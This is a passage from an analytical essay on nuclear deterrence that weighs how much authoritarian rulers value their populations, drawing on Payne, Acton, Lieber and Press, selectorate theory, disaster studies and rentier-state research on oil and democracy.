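Payne applies the official American view to present-day Russia and China. He argues that authoritarian rulers most value their military power, their political control and possibly their own lives, and that threats to the population are unlikely to put these at risk. He describes the general population in such states as "instruments of the state".

That phrase supports Payne's conclusion less well than he supposes. Rulers who treat people as instruments may not care about them but still need them. D then loses the part that comes from concern but keeps the part that comes from need, which was by far the larger part in the baseline example. Payne's conclusion is better supported if rulers can replace these people, or if other instruments, such as the army and the police, matter more to them.

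Payne also treats what rulers value most as the guide to what will deter them. But a ruler may value his own life above all the cities in his country and still refuse to lose those cities for the sake of a border province. Payne answers that any lesser loss might seem tolerable under some circumstances. He is right when the prize is large or the ruler is desperate, and those are the cases that worry planners. For smaller prizes, the threat does not have to target what the ruler values most.

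Much of the rest of Payne's case would stand even if rulers cared about their people. Deliberately attacking civilians would violate the law of armed conflict, and he quotes Henry Kissinger, who called it "the height of immorality". Threats against cities on behalf of allies also lack credibility, since carrying them out would invite the destruction of American cities. Payne cites more than four decades of agreement between Republican and Democratic administrations as support for his position. But those administrations also had legal and moral reasons and worries about credibility, so their agreement is weaker evidence about what Russian or Chinese rulers value than it first appears.

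### How many people each strategy would kill

Critics of the official policy reply that it makes little difference to the people on the ground, because military targets are often in or near cities. Payne thinks this is almost certainly wrong, citing a 2001 study by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The study estimated that up to 192 weapons aimed at Russian cities could cause nearly 60 million casualties, while about 1,300 weapons aimed at military targets could cause 11 to 17 million. These estimates average over 300,000 casualties per weapon aimed at cities and about 8,000 to 13,000 per weapon aimed at military targets.

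These figures depend on what counts as a military target. The NRDC study's chapter on counterforce attacks covers Russia's nuclear forces and what supports them: missile silos, mobile missiles, submarine and bomber bases, warhead stores, the weapons-building complex and command systems. Payne's list of things to threaten is longer and includes conventional forces and the means of political control, and Weinberger's included the industry that sustains a war. Ministries, police headquarters and steelworks are mostly in cities, so adding them would raise the number of deaths.

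Casualty estimates therefore vary enormously. Payne cites other studies that put casualties at around 100 million for deliberate attacks on the population and possibly below one million for some attacks on military targets. The Pentagon's estimates of the 1960s, by contrast, implied that leaving out urban targets would reduce deaths by only about a fifth if the weapons burst on the ground. Payne notes that the results vary with the weather, the type and location of the weapons, and especially the height at which they explode. A ground burst produces far more radioactive fallout than a burst high in the air. The NRDC figures show that an attacker who wants to spare civilians can spare tens of millions, but not that a full American retaliation against all its usual targets would do so.

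### Restoring the threat to cities

In the Atlantic Council's *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press call the policy of aiming only at military targets "a costly fiction". They think American retaliation for a Chinese or Russian attack on the homeland would kill millions of civilians even under that policy. Many of the targets are inside urban areas, and destroying hardened ones requires ground bursts whose fallout would contaminate wide areas.

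Their main complaint is that an arsenal able to absorb a first strike and then destroy hundreds of hardened military sites must be large, and must grow whenever the enemy builds more silos. They expected China's build-up to push the United States towards loading one or two thousand more warheads onto its existing missiles and bombers, and thought China and Russia would likely respond. If Washington instead threatened to retaliate against cities with a hundred high-yield warheads, a total force of a thousand might be enough to guarantee that a hundred survived.

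Lieber and Press would reserve threats against cities for the most extreme circumstance, a massive attack on American cities by a leading nuclear power, and would promise to retaliate in kind. That answers the old worry about credibility fairly well, since a president whose cities have already been destroyed can no longer protect them by holding back. Against a regional power such as North Korea, they think the best deterrent to a nuclear attack is probably the threat to destroy its remaining nuclear weapons.

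It answers the worry about D less well. Deterrence depends on what the attacking ruler minds losing, whereas retaliation in kind only matches one side's losses to the other's. Lieber and Press's two main points are also in tension. If the present policy would kill millions of civilians anyway, a ruler who fears for his cities already has every reason to be afraid, and naming the cities openly would add little. Lieber and Press call retaliation in kind the "best, simplest, and least destabilizing" way to deter a massive attack on American cities, but when they compare it with the present policy, they say only that it "may pose a stronger deterrent".

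### Acton's extra-cost argument

In *Optimal Deterrence* (2025), James Acton, a nuclear policy expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, proposes that the United States target only an adversary's conventional military forces and war-supporting industry. It would no longer target the adversary's nuclear weapons, nuclear command systems, leaders or population. He thinks the change would raise no new legal problems because American plans almost certainly include these conventional and industrial targets already.

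Acton has in mind a regional war that the United States is losing, over Taiwan or the Baltic states. A president could begin by striking Chinese ships approaching Taiwan or an isolated Russian base, where few civilians would die. If that failed, he could strike ports and airfields, and then electricity, oil and metal production. At each step, he could still threaten something worse. Acton argues that aiming at nuclear forces undermines this gradual approach, because a government that fears losing its missiles may fire them first, and because every new Chinese missile gives the United States a reason to build another warhead.

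Defenders of current policy answer that Russia and China value their nuclear forces, so an effective punishment has to include destroying them. Franklin Miller, who helped design American nuclear strategy, holds that the United States must be able to threaten the key assets of both countries, separately and together. Acton accepts that these governments value their nuclear weapons. But he argues that what matters is how much worse off a country would be if it also lost its nuclear forces after an all-out war had already destroyed its army and economy, not how much it values those forces in peacetime.

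Suppose a leader weighs the loss of his conventional forces and war industry, including the death and ruin that destroying them would cause, at 100, and the loss of his nuclear forces alone at 40. The combined loss may be only 105, rather than 140, because nuclear weapons are useful mainly for defending a country, seizing territory or gaining prestige. After the first loss, he has little left to defend, no army to seize territory with and few people to impress, so the weapons are worth perhaps 5 to him.

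If he puts the chance of retaliation at 0.9, his expected loss is 90 without strikes on nuclear forces and 94.5 with them. The extra targets change his decision only if the gain from attacking lies between those two figures. Acton argues that the United States accepts an arms race and a greater risk of nuclear war for that narrow advantage.

The argument works against city threats too. Acton expects hundreds of millions of Chinese and Russian citizens to be dead or dying after a large-scale nuclear war, even if no weapons had been aimed at them. A further salvo at residential districts would add little to the death toll. Acton's figure is far higher than any of the NRDC estimates, partly because it covers both countries and partly because it includes people who would die after food production and other basic services collapsed.

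The 100, however, includes those deaths. Acton lists them first among the losses, ahead of the ruined economy and the annihilated army. A ruler who does not mind them may put the total much lower. If civilian deaths accounted for 70 of the 100, a ruler indifferent to them would weigh the loss of conventional forces and industry at 30, giving an expected loss of 27. He would then attack for a gain of 30. If the loss of his nuclear forces still added 5, threatening them as well would raise the expected loss to 31.5 and deter him. The extra loss from threatening another target is therefore safe to ignore only while the expected loss from the rest of the threat comfortably exceeds the gain.

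A leader's own life is the hardest item to dismiss as a minor addition. Acton writes that national prestige would hardly concern any Chinese or Russian leaders who "happened to survive the apocalypse". He is surely right about prestige, but a leader who expected to survive in a deep shelter that the United States had promised not to target would still have his life to lose, and he might value it more than his missiles.

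## Selectorate theory and whose losses a ruler must count

Brown and Weinberger left the general population off their lists of what Soviet leaders valued, but they had little evidence and were describing only one government. Selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and colleagues set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), gives a more general reason why a ruler might mind some deaths far more than others. They assume that leaders want above all to stay in office, because they can achieve little else without it, and then ask whose support a leader needs. In the baseline example, political support made up 5 of the 30 points in D. According to the theory, that support comes from a handful of people in some countries and from millions in others.

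### Who keeps a ruler in power

The selectorate, S, is everyone who has a formal or practical say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in power. In a modern democracy, S is the electorate, and the size of W depends on the voting rules. In a one-party state, S might be the party's members and W a small group of powerful officials, while the rest of the population has no say in who rules them.

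The leader can spend her revenue on public goods or private goods, or keep it. Public goods benefit everyone in the country. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002), which presents the model most compactly, counts national security among them, along with the rule of law and the protection of property. Private goods go only to the people she picks, and include monopolies, bribes, and access to shops that sell foreign goods during shortages.

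Suppose a ruler has 50 to spend. She can build shelters worth 1 to each person in the country, or she can divide the 50 among her supporters. If she needs 10 supporters, each would get 5 in cash, so she pays them because they prefer the cash. If she needs 100, each would get only 0.5, so they prefer the shelters and she builds them. She switches at 50 supporters. The number of other people the shelters would save doesn't affect her choice. In a country of a million, the shelters would be worth a million in total, but a ruler with 10 supporters would still hand out the cash. If AI let her run the army and the tax office with 10 trusted people instead of 100, she would stop building shelters.

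Real policies usually mix public and private goods. A ruler with 10 supporters might still build the shelters if some of those supporters owned the cement works and would profit from the construction.

The contrast between public and private goods also leaves out club goods, which fall between the two because they benefit one group and exclude others. Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, argue that some of the theory's predictions depend on a few peculiar modelling choices that its core assumptions do not justify. Without those choices, leaders of more inclusive regimes do not clearly rely on public goods to stay in office, and may provide club goods instead. The ruler with 100 supporters could build shelters only in the districts where those supporters live. If that cost 20 and gave each of them the same protection, she could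 hand out the other 30 in cash, and each supporter would get 1.3 instead of 1.

Disaster relief can depend on politics in democracies too. Quiroz Flores and Smith (2013), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, cite research by Jowei Chen on hurricane relief in Florida. Storm intensity accounted for only about 49 percent of the variation in relief, and much of the rest depended on political alignment and turnout. So a large coalition gives a leader reason to protect many people, but perhaps not those who vote for the other party.

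### Why supporters stay loyal

A ruler keeps her supporters only if a rival cannot outbid her. In the model, she first names her coalition and says what she will give it. A challenger then names his coalition, which must include at least one of her supporters, and says what he will give it. Because she keeps no more supporters than she needs, one defector can remove her from power if the challenger has enough other backers.

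The challenger can promise to spend the whole 50 this year, which is 5 for each of 10 supporters. His promises about later years are much less credible. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that people feel some personal affinity for each leader, such as friendship or a shared ideology. People know who is close to the present ruler, but they don't learn who is close to the challenger until he takes office. He then rebuilds his coalition from the people closest to him, so someone who helped him into power has only a W/S chance of staying in the coalition.

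The ruler can therefore pay less than 5. If she pays each supporter g a year, and supporters give all later years together as much weight as the present one, they stay loyal when

g + g ≥ 5 + (W/S) × g

The left side is what a loyal supporter gets now and later. The right side is the challenger's one large payment, plus a chance of ordinary pay afterwards. If the selectorate has 1,000 members, W/S is 0.01, and the ruler must pay each supporter about 2.5. She spends 25 and keeps the other 25. If the selectorate has 20 members, W/S is 0.5. A defector then has an even chance of keeping his place, so she must pay each supporter 3.3 and keeps less than 17. This simplifies the published model, which also includes public goods and assumes that each extra unit of money is worth slightly less than the last.

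Loyalty largely disappears when the ruler relies on public goods. A supporter who deserts her can still use the shelters under her successor, so losing his place in the coalition does him little harm. In the extreme case, where she provides only public goods, the published equations imply that she must spend all her resources to match the challenger. This is how the theory explains why democratic leaders who govern well often lose office while autocrats who govern badly keep it.

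In the model, the more weight supporters give to the future, the less the ruler has to pay them, because she can promise future pay and the challenger cannot. Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita extend the model in *Political Life Cycles* by letting leaders learn gradually whom they can trust. In this version, a leader who has been in office longer spends less on keeping her coalition loyal.

### Nuclear threats in the model

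Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues do not apply this model to nuclear targeting, so its implications for deterrence are inferences. Deaths outside the coalition matter to the ruler mainly because they reduce her revenue and change the risk of revolt.

The ruler with 10 supporters and a selectorate of 1,000 collects 50, pays out 25 and keeps 25. If a nuclear strike killed half of her taxpayers and revenue fell to 25, a challenger would inherit the same reduced revenue and could offer each supporter only 2.5. She could keep their support by paying each about 1.3, which would leave about 12.5 for herself. She would be half as rich but, in the model, just as secure, so a ruler who wants power more than money would have lost rather little.

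The selectorate model leaves out fixed costs, such as the army that put the prince in Lane's model into deficit. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also suggest that rulers use the money they keep to buy loyalty in a crisis. If so, a ruler with 12.5 left over is less safe than one with 25, and would have only half the usual reserve in the year after a nuclear strike, when a crisis is likely.

The original model does not include revolt. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith added it later in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*. A ruler who fears revolution can appease potential rebels by providing more public goods, or she can make it harder for them to organize by restricting assembly and information. Her choice depends partly on whether her money comes from taxes or from rents such as oil. A nuclear strike would kill potential rebels but also enrage the survivors, so a ruler might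 not know whether it would make revolt more likely.

Threats to the coalition work differently. They work mainly on the ruler's 10 supporters, who can remove her before she attacks. The ruler has less reason to fear losing them, because the selectorate contains 990 other people who would like their jobs. In the model, dead supporters are about as easy to replace as disloyal ones, apart from the loss of the ruler's closest friends.

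Suppose that each supporter values staying alive at 20 and expects later pay worth 2.5, so he would lose 22.5 by dying. If the ruler's plan for war gives him a one in ten chance of dying, his expected loss is 2.25. To keep him, she would have to raise this year's pay from 2.5 to almost 4.8, which is nearly all of the 5 she can offer. If the chance is one in five, she would have to pay 7, which is more than she has. Her supporters desert her for a challenger who promises peace, and the war doesn't happen. An ordinary citizen may value his life just as highly, but he can't make her compensate him for the risk.

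A small coalition is also cheap to protect, because ten people and their families would fit in one deep bunker. If that reduced each supporter's risk to one in a hundred, the ruler could go to war and keep them loyal for about 2.7 each. The calculation also assumes that the supporters know what she is planning, but she could order a surprise attack after consulting only two of them, both generals.

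A foreign government would also have to know who the supporters are. Gallagher and Hanson (2015), in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, doubt that the ideas of a selectorate and a winning coalition are much use in autocracies where formal rules for replacing the leader are missing or mean little. They call the theory "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule. Their objection is serious for anyone who wants to threaten the coalition, because a planner may be right that a dictator depends on few people and still not know whether the head of the secret police is one of them or will soon be imprisoned.

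The model assumes that all leaders care only about holding office and keeping money, so it cannot show that autocrats in particular are indifferent to civilian deaths. The 5 points for concern in the baseline example therefore have no equivalent in the theory. A democratic leader in the model protects people to stay in office, just as a dictator bribes generals. The theory can be used to estimate how much protection people would get from a leader who felt nothing for them.

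### War effort and defeat

Bueno de Mesquita and his three co-authors had already applied the theory to conventional war in a 1999 article, *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*. Victory is largely a public good, so a leader with a large coalition has good reason to spend on it, while one with a small coalition does better by saving the money for her supporters. They conclude that democratic leaders put more extra resources into a war once they are in one, which makes democracies unattractive to attack. Defeat is also more likely to cost a democratic leader her job, so democratic leaders start only wars they expect to win.

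The article does not draw out the implication for deterrence, but if an autocrat can lose a war and stay in office, a threat of defeat is weaker against her than against a prime minister. The same may be true of a threat to punish her country. But the rulers who survived ordinary defeats mostly kept their treasuries, their palaces and the supporters who lived off both. A nuclear strike on the cities might leave an autocrat with nothing to pay her supporters with.

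In the theory, coalition size also affects G, the gain from attacking. Recovering a province that would make every citizen a little prouder is a public good, like the shelters, and a ruler with 10 supporters gets little from providing it. She has more to gain from an oil field, which she can divide among them. A small coalition can reduce both what a ruler could win and what she could lose, and whether she becomes harder to deter depends on which falls further. Arena and Nicoletti's objection applies here too. They find that the theory's core assumptions alone do not clearly predict the democratic peace, the tendency of democracies not to fight each other.

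Jessica Weeks challenged the idea that small coalitions leave rulers free to start wars in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012). She argued that in some dictatorships the people around the leader can punish him for reckless decisions abroad. She compared how often three kinds of autocracy start military conflicts. Civilian regimes with powerful elites, such as a party that can remove its leader, were no more belligerent overall than democracies. Military juntas can also remove their leaders, but their officers are readier than civilians to use force. Personal dictators have nobody who can reliably restrain them.

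Weeks also disputes the theory's explanation for loyalty. Members of a small coalition often have power of their own, from seniority, competence or a command, and do not lose it when the leader falls. In the example, a supporter in a selectorate of 1,000 had a one in a hundred chance of keeping his place under a new ruler. If a general thinks his chance is nine in ten, the ruler must pay him over 4.5 instead of 2.5. A ruler surrounded by such generals has little money left to buy their consent to a dangerous war.

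Argentina's generals behaved as Weeks would expect. They removed Leopoldo Galtieri as president within days of the surrender in the Falklands in June 1982. But they turned on him because he had lost the islands, in a war that killed about 650 Argentines out of some 28 million. Elites may punish a leader for losing a war without punishing him for the deaths it caused. Any of Argentina's elites who survived a nuclear attack on Buenos Aires, where most of them lived, would probably punish the leader whose war had led to it.

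Weeks's findings suggest that the size of the coalition matters less for deterrence than whether its members could remove the ruler and keep their own positions. A politburo of 15 men can have more control over its leader than a million-member ruling party has over a dictator who appoints all its officials.

### Whether large coalitions keep people alive

If the theory is right, leaders with large coalitions should do more to keep ordinary people alive. Consistent with this, the 2003 book estimated that people in countries with the largest coalitions could expect to live nearly 13.5 years longer than people in countries with the smallest.

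Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, showed that this figure was more than four times too large, which would put the real difference at under three and a half years. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' book measured coalition size, W, with much the same data that scholars use to measure democracy, and the two have a correlation of about 0.8. To control for democracy, they removed from it everything that W could predict and put only the remainder into their equations, which credited W with everything the two had in common. Clarke and Stone proved that this gives the same estimate of W's effect as leaving democracy out altogether.

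They then ran the same tests with democracy itself included in the equations. Of 70 published estimates, 28 lost their statistical significance and another 5 were significant in the opposite direction. The original method had exaggerated the effect of coalition size in 64 of the 70. The estimated effect on government spending as a share of the economy changed from 2.3 to -4.5. A few results grew stronger, including those for the number of doctors and immunity to measles.

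The four replied in the same journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2008). They accepted that the method was wrong and ran new tests without it, controlling for the parts of democracy that W does not include. In these tests, coalition size had the predicted and statistically significant effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods. This is a good result, but it depends on dividing democracy into the part that belongs to W and the part that doesn't, and Clarke and Stone had found little support for the theory when they used a different measure of coalition size.

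Both sides were working with a very rough measure. W takes only five values, and scholars build it from facts such as whether a regime is military and how openly it recruits its chief executive, not from a count of supporters. The established democracies of western Europe score 1, newer ones such as Indonesia 0.75, and Saudi Arabia and Kuwait generally 0.25. Pakistan scored 0 after Pervez Musharraf's coup in 1999. Gallagher and Hanson think these flaws call into question even the book's central findings about how long rulers survive. The dispute matters less for deterrence than for the theory, since both camps agree that democracies tend to look after people better, whatever the reason. It matters more for predictions about AI, because a country could keep its elections while its leader came to depend on fewer people.

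### Disasters and leaders' survival

Nobody has data on how leaders fare after losing their cities to nuclear weapons. The closest evidence comes from natural disasters. Quiroz Flores and Smith studied 1,111 leaders between 1961 and 2004 and asked whether disasters, and the deaths they caused, made a leader more likely to lose office. Their disaster database includes any event that killed at least ten people, affected at least a hundred, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. They controlled for income, growth, population and the leader's age.

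They expected deaths to endanger leaders with large coalitions, because voters would blame them for failing to prepare. An autocrat's few supporters would probably escape harm, and she could compensate them if they didn't. But a disaster could threaten an autocrat whatever the death toll, by crowding angry people into camps where they could organize protests more easily.

The results mostly fit the theory. Five disasters in a year, with no deaths, raised an autocrat's risk of losing office by about 20 percent and lowered a democratic leader's by about 7 percent. If 10,000 people died, the democratic leader's risk nearly doubled, while the autocrat's hardly changed. In the most autocratic countries, each additional disaster raised protest by about 2 percent, but the number of deaths had no clear effect.

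The finding about deaths matters most for whether rulers mind losing their people, but it is fragile. The estimate for autocrats is close to zero but very imprecise. Its margin of error runs from roughly halving their risk to slightly more than doubling it, so the data cannot rule out that 10,000 deaths endanger an autocrat as much as a democratic leader. The difference between autocrats and democrats in this model is not statistically significant either. Quiroz Flores and Smith also reran their tests with a standard democracy score in place of W and describe the results as similar. That is true for the number of disasters, but the contrast for deaths disappears. In the rerun, 10,000 deaths raise the estimated risk by roughly a third in both autocracies and democracies, and the estimate for autocracies is too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

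The study also offers little evidence about losses on a nuclear scale. Disasters killed 10,000 people in about 1 percent of the country-years in the data, and in about 0.2 percent of those for democracies, while McNamara's 1963 test required 68 million dead. Rulers also don't cause earthquakes, but a ruler who started a nuclear war would have caused the retaliation, and her people and generals would know it.

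The cases in the article are more persuasive evidence that rulers can treat survivors as a greater danger than deaths, because, as Quiroz Flores and Smith write, "Dead people cannot revolt." When Cyclone Nargis hit Burma in 2008, the military government made no effort to evacuate people. Afterwards it stopped survivors from seeking help in larger towns, and within a week the army began driving them out of makeshift camps, schools and monasteries.

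China mounted a large relief operation after the 2008 earthquake in Sichuan, a politically and economically powerful province where the government feared protest. After the 2010 earthquake in the remote province of Qinghai, it gave only half-hearted help and suffered few political consequences. The Communist Party's coalition was much the same size both times, but the party treated the victims according to how much trouble they could cause.

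Capitals get the most protection. Quiroz Flores (2018), in *Protecting People from Natural Disasters*, compared countries' use of sea-level monitoring stations, which help warn of hazards such as tsunamis. Countries with larger coalitions generally protected their people more thoroughly. But governments of every type, including single-party regimes, deployed the stations aggressively where the capital was near the coast. A tsunami warning in the capital protects ministers and generals along with several million people whom the ruler may not need.

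## Rentier states and rulers who do not live on taxes

In the selectorate model, a nuclear strike that kills half of a ruler's taxpayers leaves her just as secure but half as rich. If her money came from oil wells instead, she might hardly be poorer. Several governments have relied mainly on oil revenue for more than half a century, and they are the closest existing cases to rulers who don't need their people for money.

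### What makes a state a rentier state

In economics, rent is the income an owner receives for possessing something scarce, such as farmland or a mine, as distinct from wages and profits. In the study of politics, rents are income a government receives from a resource or asset with little labour by its citizens. A rentier state gets most of its income from rents and only a little from taxing its citizens.

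Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its modern meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. He applied it to states that receive substantial rents from "foreign individuals, concerns or governments" (quoted in Ross, 2001, *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*). The Egyptian economist Hazem Beblawi developed the idea in *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (Beblawi, 1987), his chapter in a book he edited with Giacomo Luciani. He explained that the money has to come from abroad because a landlord can live on his countrymen's rent only if they produce enough to pay it, whereas foreign payments can support a whole economy that produces little else.

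Beblawi also required that only a few people generate the rents and that the government be the main recipient. The Arab oil states of the 1980s met both conditions, because oil supplied more than 90 percent of their government revenue but employed no more than 2 or 3 percent of their workers. A country that lives on tourism doesn't qualify, because so many of its people work to earn the income.

### How rents reduce a ruler's need for people

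The kings Tilly described had to bargain with their subjects because they wanted their money. An oil state can do without that money, and Beblawi thought that people who pay virtually no taxes are "far less demanding in terms of political participation". John Waterbury, a Middle East specialist whom Ross quotes, disagreed, arguing that heavy taxes in the region had provoked revolts, especially in the countryside, but no pressure for democracy. If he is right, low taxes can't explain why these countries have no powerful parliaments.

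Rulers can also use rents to buy support. In the early 1950s Sheikh Abdullah al-Salim of Kuwait began buying land from notable families at prices that had little to do with its market value. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates later copied him. Oil governments also gave jobs to most citizens who wanted one. According to Beblawi, their civil servants usually saw their main duty as being available in the office during working hours.

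Rents can pay for soldiers and secret police too. The Shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil wealth on the military, but he still fell in 1979, after striking oil workers had cut production by more than two-thirds in the autumn of 1978. A ruler who lives on oil may need only one worker in forty, but those workers can stop his income within weeks by striking.

### Losing half the people

Suppose a state has revenue of 100, with 90 from taxes and 10 from rents. If a war kills half of its people and each survivor pays the same tax as before, taxes fall to 45, rents stay at 10, and the ruler has 55 left. If 10 had come from taxes and 90 from rents, the same deaths would reduce taxes to 5, and the ruler would still have 95.

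The figure of 95 depends on the wells, the ports and the foreign buyers all surviving. The table shows what happens to each state's revenue if they don't.

| Share of rents that survives | State that lived on taxes | State that lived on rents |
|---|---|---|
| All | 55 | 95 |
| Half | 50 | 50 |
| None | 45 | 5 |

Once half the rents are gone, the rentier state has no advantage left. If they all go, it is far worse off because it has no tax base.

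The difference could decide whether a threat deters. In the baseline example, revenue and labour made up 15 of the 30 points in D. Suppose those 15 points correspond to losing 45 in revenue, every unit of revenue counts equally, and the other 15 points don't change. A rentier ruler who lost only 5 in revenue would lose less than 2 points. D would be under 17 and the expected loss about 13, too little to outweigh a gain of 20, so he would attack. But if the strike also ended his rents, he would lose 95 in revenue, or almost 32 points. D would then be nearly 47 and the expected loss about 37. He would be easier to deter than a ruler who lives on taxes, provided the threat covered his ports.

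The people of an oil state may even be a net expense to its ruler. If the rentier ruler spent 60 on public jobs and subsidies, halving the population would save him 30 and cost him 5. But that spending bought him support, and frightened survivors might want more money than before.

A nuclear attack on a rentier state's cities would probably also damage its oil income. Oil leaves a country through a small number of pipelines, refineries and ports, and many ports are in cities, so warheads aimed at people could destroy them even if nobody targeted oil. Ukraine has seriously damaged Russia's oil trade with much smaller weapons. According to The Insider's *Russia's oil and gas revenues fall 17% in 2026* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, Russia collected 5.47 trillion roubles from oil and gas in the first nine months of the year, down from 6.61 trillion a year earlier, even though the price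 of its main export crude roughly doubled over the same months. Ukrainian attacks had reduced output and exports, and a stronger rouble also reduced what each barrel was worth to the treasury.

A ruler who lives on oil revenue also needs customers. Many of them might not survive a large nuclear war, and the rest might refuse to trade with a government that had started one.

Rents that a government has already saved are harder to destroy. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Kuwaiti government fled to Saudi Arabia and lived on foreign investments bought with oil money. For seven months it governed no territory and collected no taxes, but it could still pay its bills. Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells as they left, yet the ruling family returned to power. But Kuwait was the victim in that war, and a ruler who had just attacked a nuclear power could hardly count on banks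 in London and New York to keep paying him.

### Whether oil makes rulers less accountable

Rents might make rulers less accountable, readier to fight, or harder to deter. Researchers have tested the effect on accountability most thoroughly, but less accountable rulers are not necessarily harder to deter, because a ruler who doesn't have to answer to voters can still fear losing his capital city.

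Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports were less democratic five years later, after allowing for their income, their earlier democracy score, the Muslim share of their population and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies. Relying on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a state's score by about 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but food exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings governments little rent.

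Ross then tested the explanations. States that raised more of their revenue from personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17 percent. Government spending accounted for 7 percent of the effect and military spending for 6 percent. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but didn't have more soldiers. These results are consistent with rentier theory but leave most of the effect unexplained.

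In a footnote, he also reported a serious weakness. When he compared each country only with itself over time, oil no longer had a statistically significant effect. Perhaps oil states would have been undemocratic even without oil, for older reasons such as their history as colonies or monarchies.

In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used data from 1800 to 2006 to test whether countries became less democratic as their own resource wealth grew. They found no sign that they did. Of 53 states that relied on resources, they judged that the wealth had helped democracy or made no difference in 45, and might have harmed it in the other 8.

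Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis with the same data but allowed oil's effect to differ before and after about 1980. They found no strong effect before then and a large one afterwards. They attribute this to foreign companies keeping most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments seized the companies' assets or forced better terms on them. Most of the two centuries of data also provide little evidence about oil's effect, since as late as 1949 only four countries produced at least $100 worth of oil per person a year.

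Andersen and Ross also objected to how Haber and Menaldo counted countries. Many oil states became more democratic, but the rest of the world democratized more. After 1980, countries with little or no oil became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted as producers only countries with at least $500 worth of oil per person, the ratio rose to five to one.

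Andersen and Ross's reply is persuasive, partly because rentier theory predicts this timing. Rents can free a ruler from depending on taxpayers only if the ruler receives them, and the same would be true of income from AI. Andersen and Ross chose the break after others had published the data, but the result holds for any break between 1982 and 1990.

Latin America is an exception. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning showing that the region's oil-rich countries have been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. Dunning argues this is because wealthy families have less reason to fear elections when a government can pay for its promises with oil money instead of theirs. Anar Ahmadov's 2014 meta-analysis of 29 studies found that oil goes with less democracy worldwide, but the relationship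 differs between regions.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that oil has helped autocrats stay in power since about 1980, but weaker evidence that it turns democracies into autocracies. These researchers measured elections and limits on executive power. They did not study whether rulers with oil revenue care less when their people die.

### Norway and Equatorial Guinea

According to Ross, fuel exports were worth over 13 percent of Norway's GDP in 1995, slightly more than his latest figure for Iran. But before drillers found the country's first big oilfield in 1969, Norwegians had adopted a constitution in 1814, made governments answer to parliament in 1884 and given all adults the vote by 1913. Any government that wanted to keep the oil money for itself would have had to get past a free press, the courts and the next election. Norway went on taxing its citizens heavily and put much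 of its oil income into a fund that parliament oversees.

Equatorial Guinea became independent from Spain in 1968. Its first president, Francisco Macías Nguema, killed or drove into exile perhaps a third of the population. His nephew, Teodoro Obiang, overthrew him in 1979 and had him shot. When companies found a large offshore oilfield in 1995, Obiang had already ruled for sixteen years, and no court or parliament could restrain him. The oil rents went to him, and he was still in office forty years after his coup. In 2017 a Paris court convicted his son, the vice-president, of laundering embezzled public money, some of which he had spent on a mansion and sports cars.

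Ross's estimates show the same contrast in a milder form. He imagined a country of 20 million people that discovers enough oil to export $10 billion worth a year. Its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points within five years if its income had been $800 per person, but by only 0.16 points if its income had been $8,000.

Norway also shows that a government can still depend on its population when it doesn't depend on taxpayers. Its sovereign wealth fund is worth several times its annual GDP, so the government could lose most of its taxpayers and remain solvent for years. Nobody concludes from this that a Norwegian prime minister would accept the destruction of Oslo, since voters choose the government and the prime minister presumably cares about them.

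Macías poses the opposite problem for rentier theory, which is that a frightened or deranged ruler may destroy even the workers he needs. He had no oil, and his country lived largely on cocoa, which takes many workers to grow. He still ruined both the plantations and the people.

### Whether oil makes rulers readier to fight

In *Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (2010), Jeff Colgan found that petrostates took part in militarized disputes between states from 1945 to 2001 over 50 percent more often than other countries did. Petrostates here are states whose net oil exports are worth at least a tenth of GDP, and the disputes range from threats and shows of force to full-scale war.

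Colgan doesn't think oil is enough on its own to make a state aggressive. Revolutions tend to bring to power people who take risks and want to change the world, and oil money then protects them from rivals at home if a foreign conflict goes badly. Saddam Hussein attacked Iran in 1980, fought for eight years without winning, and attacked Kuwait in 1990. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait also had plenty of oil in this period, but their conservative monarchs started few conflicts.

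Colgan's finding is fairly good evidence that oil makes revolutionary governments more aggressive, but it doesn't show much about oil rulers in general. There have been few revolutionary petrostates, so a few leaders, such as Saddam and Muammar Gaddafi, strongly influence the result. Oil money also buys weapons, which could make a ruler more aggressive even if he answered to his people.

A ruler who starts more disputes is not necessarily harder to deter. He may pick fights with weak neighbours and leave nuclear powers alone. Oil might raise G by making him ambitious, or make losing less politically damaging, without changing how he would feel if his cities were destroyed.

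### Russia's bought soldiers

There is little evidence that rents make rulers harder to deter. The revenue example shows how they could, but only if the rents survive, and Colgan's disputes measure something else. Russia's war against Ukraine partly tests whether resource income lets a ruler absorb heavy losses. McCabe (2026), in *Russian Blood and Treasure*, estimated that about 450,000 Russian soldiers had died by summer 2026. In *More than 700,000 Russian troops died in the war in Ukraine* (2026), the Russian news site Meduza, working with Mediazona from leaked government records, put the figure at over 700,000 by late September. Its total includes missing soldiers, many of whom are probably dead.

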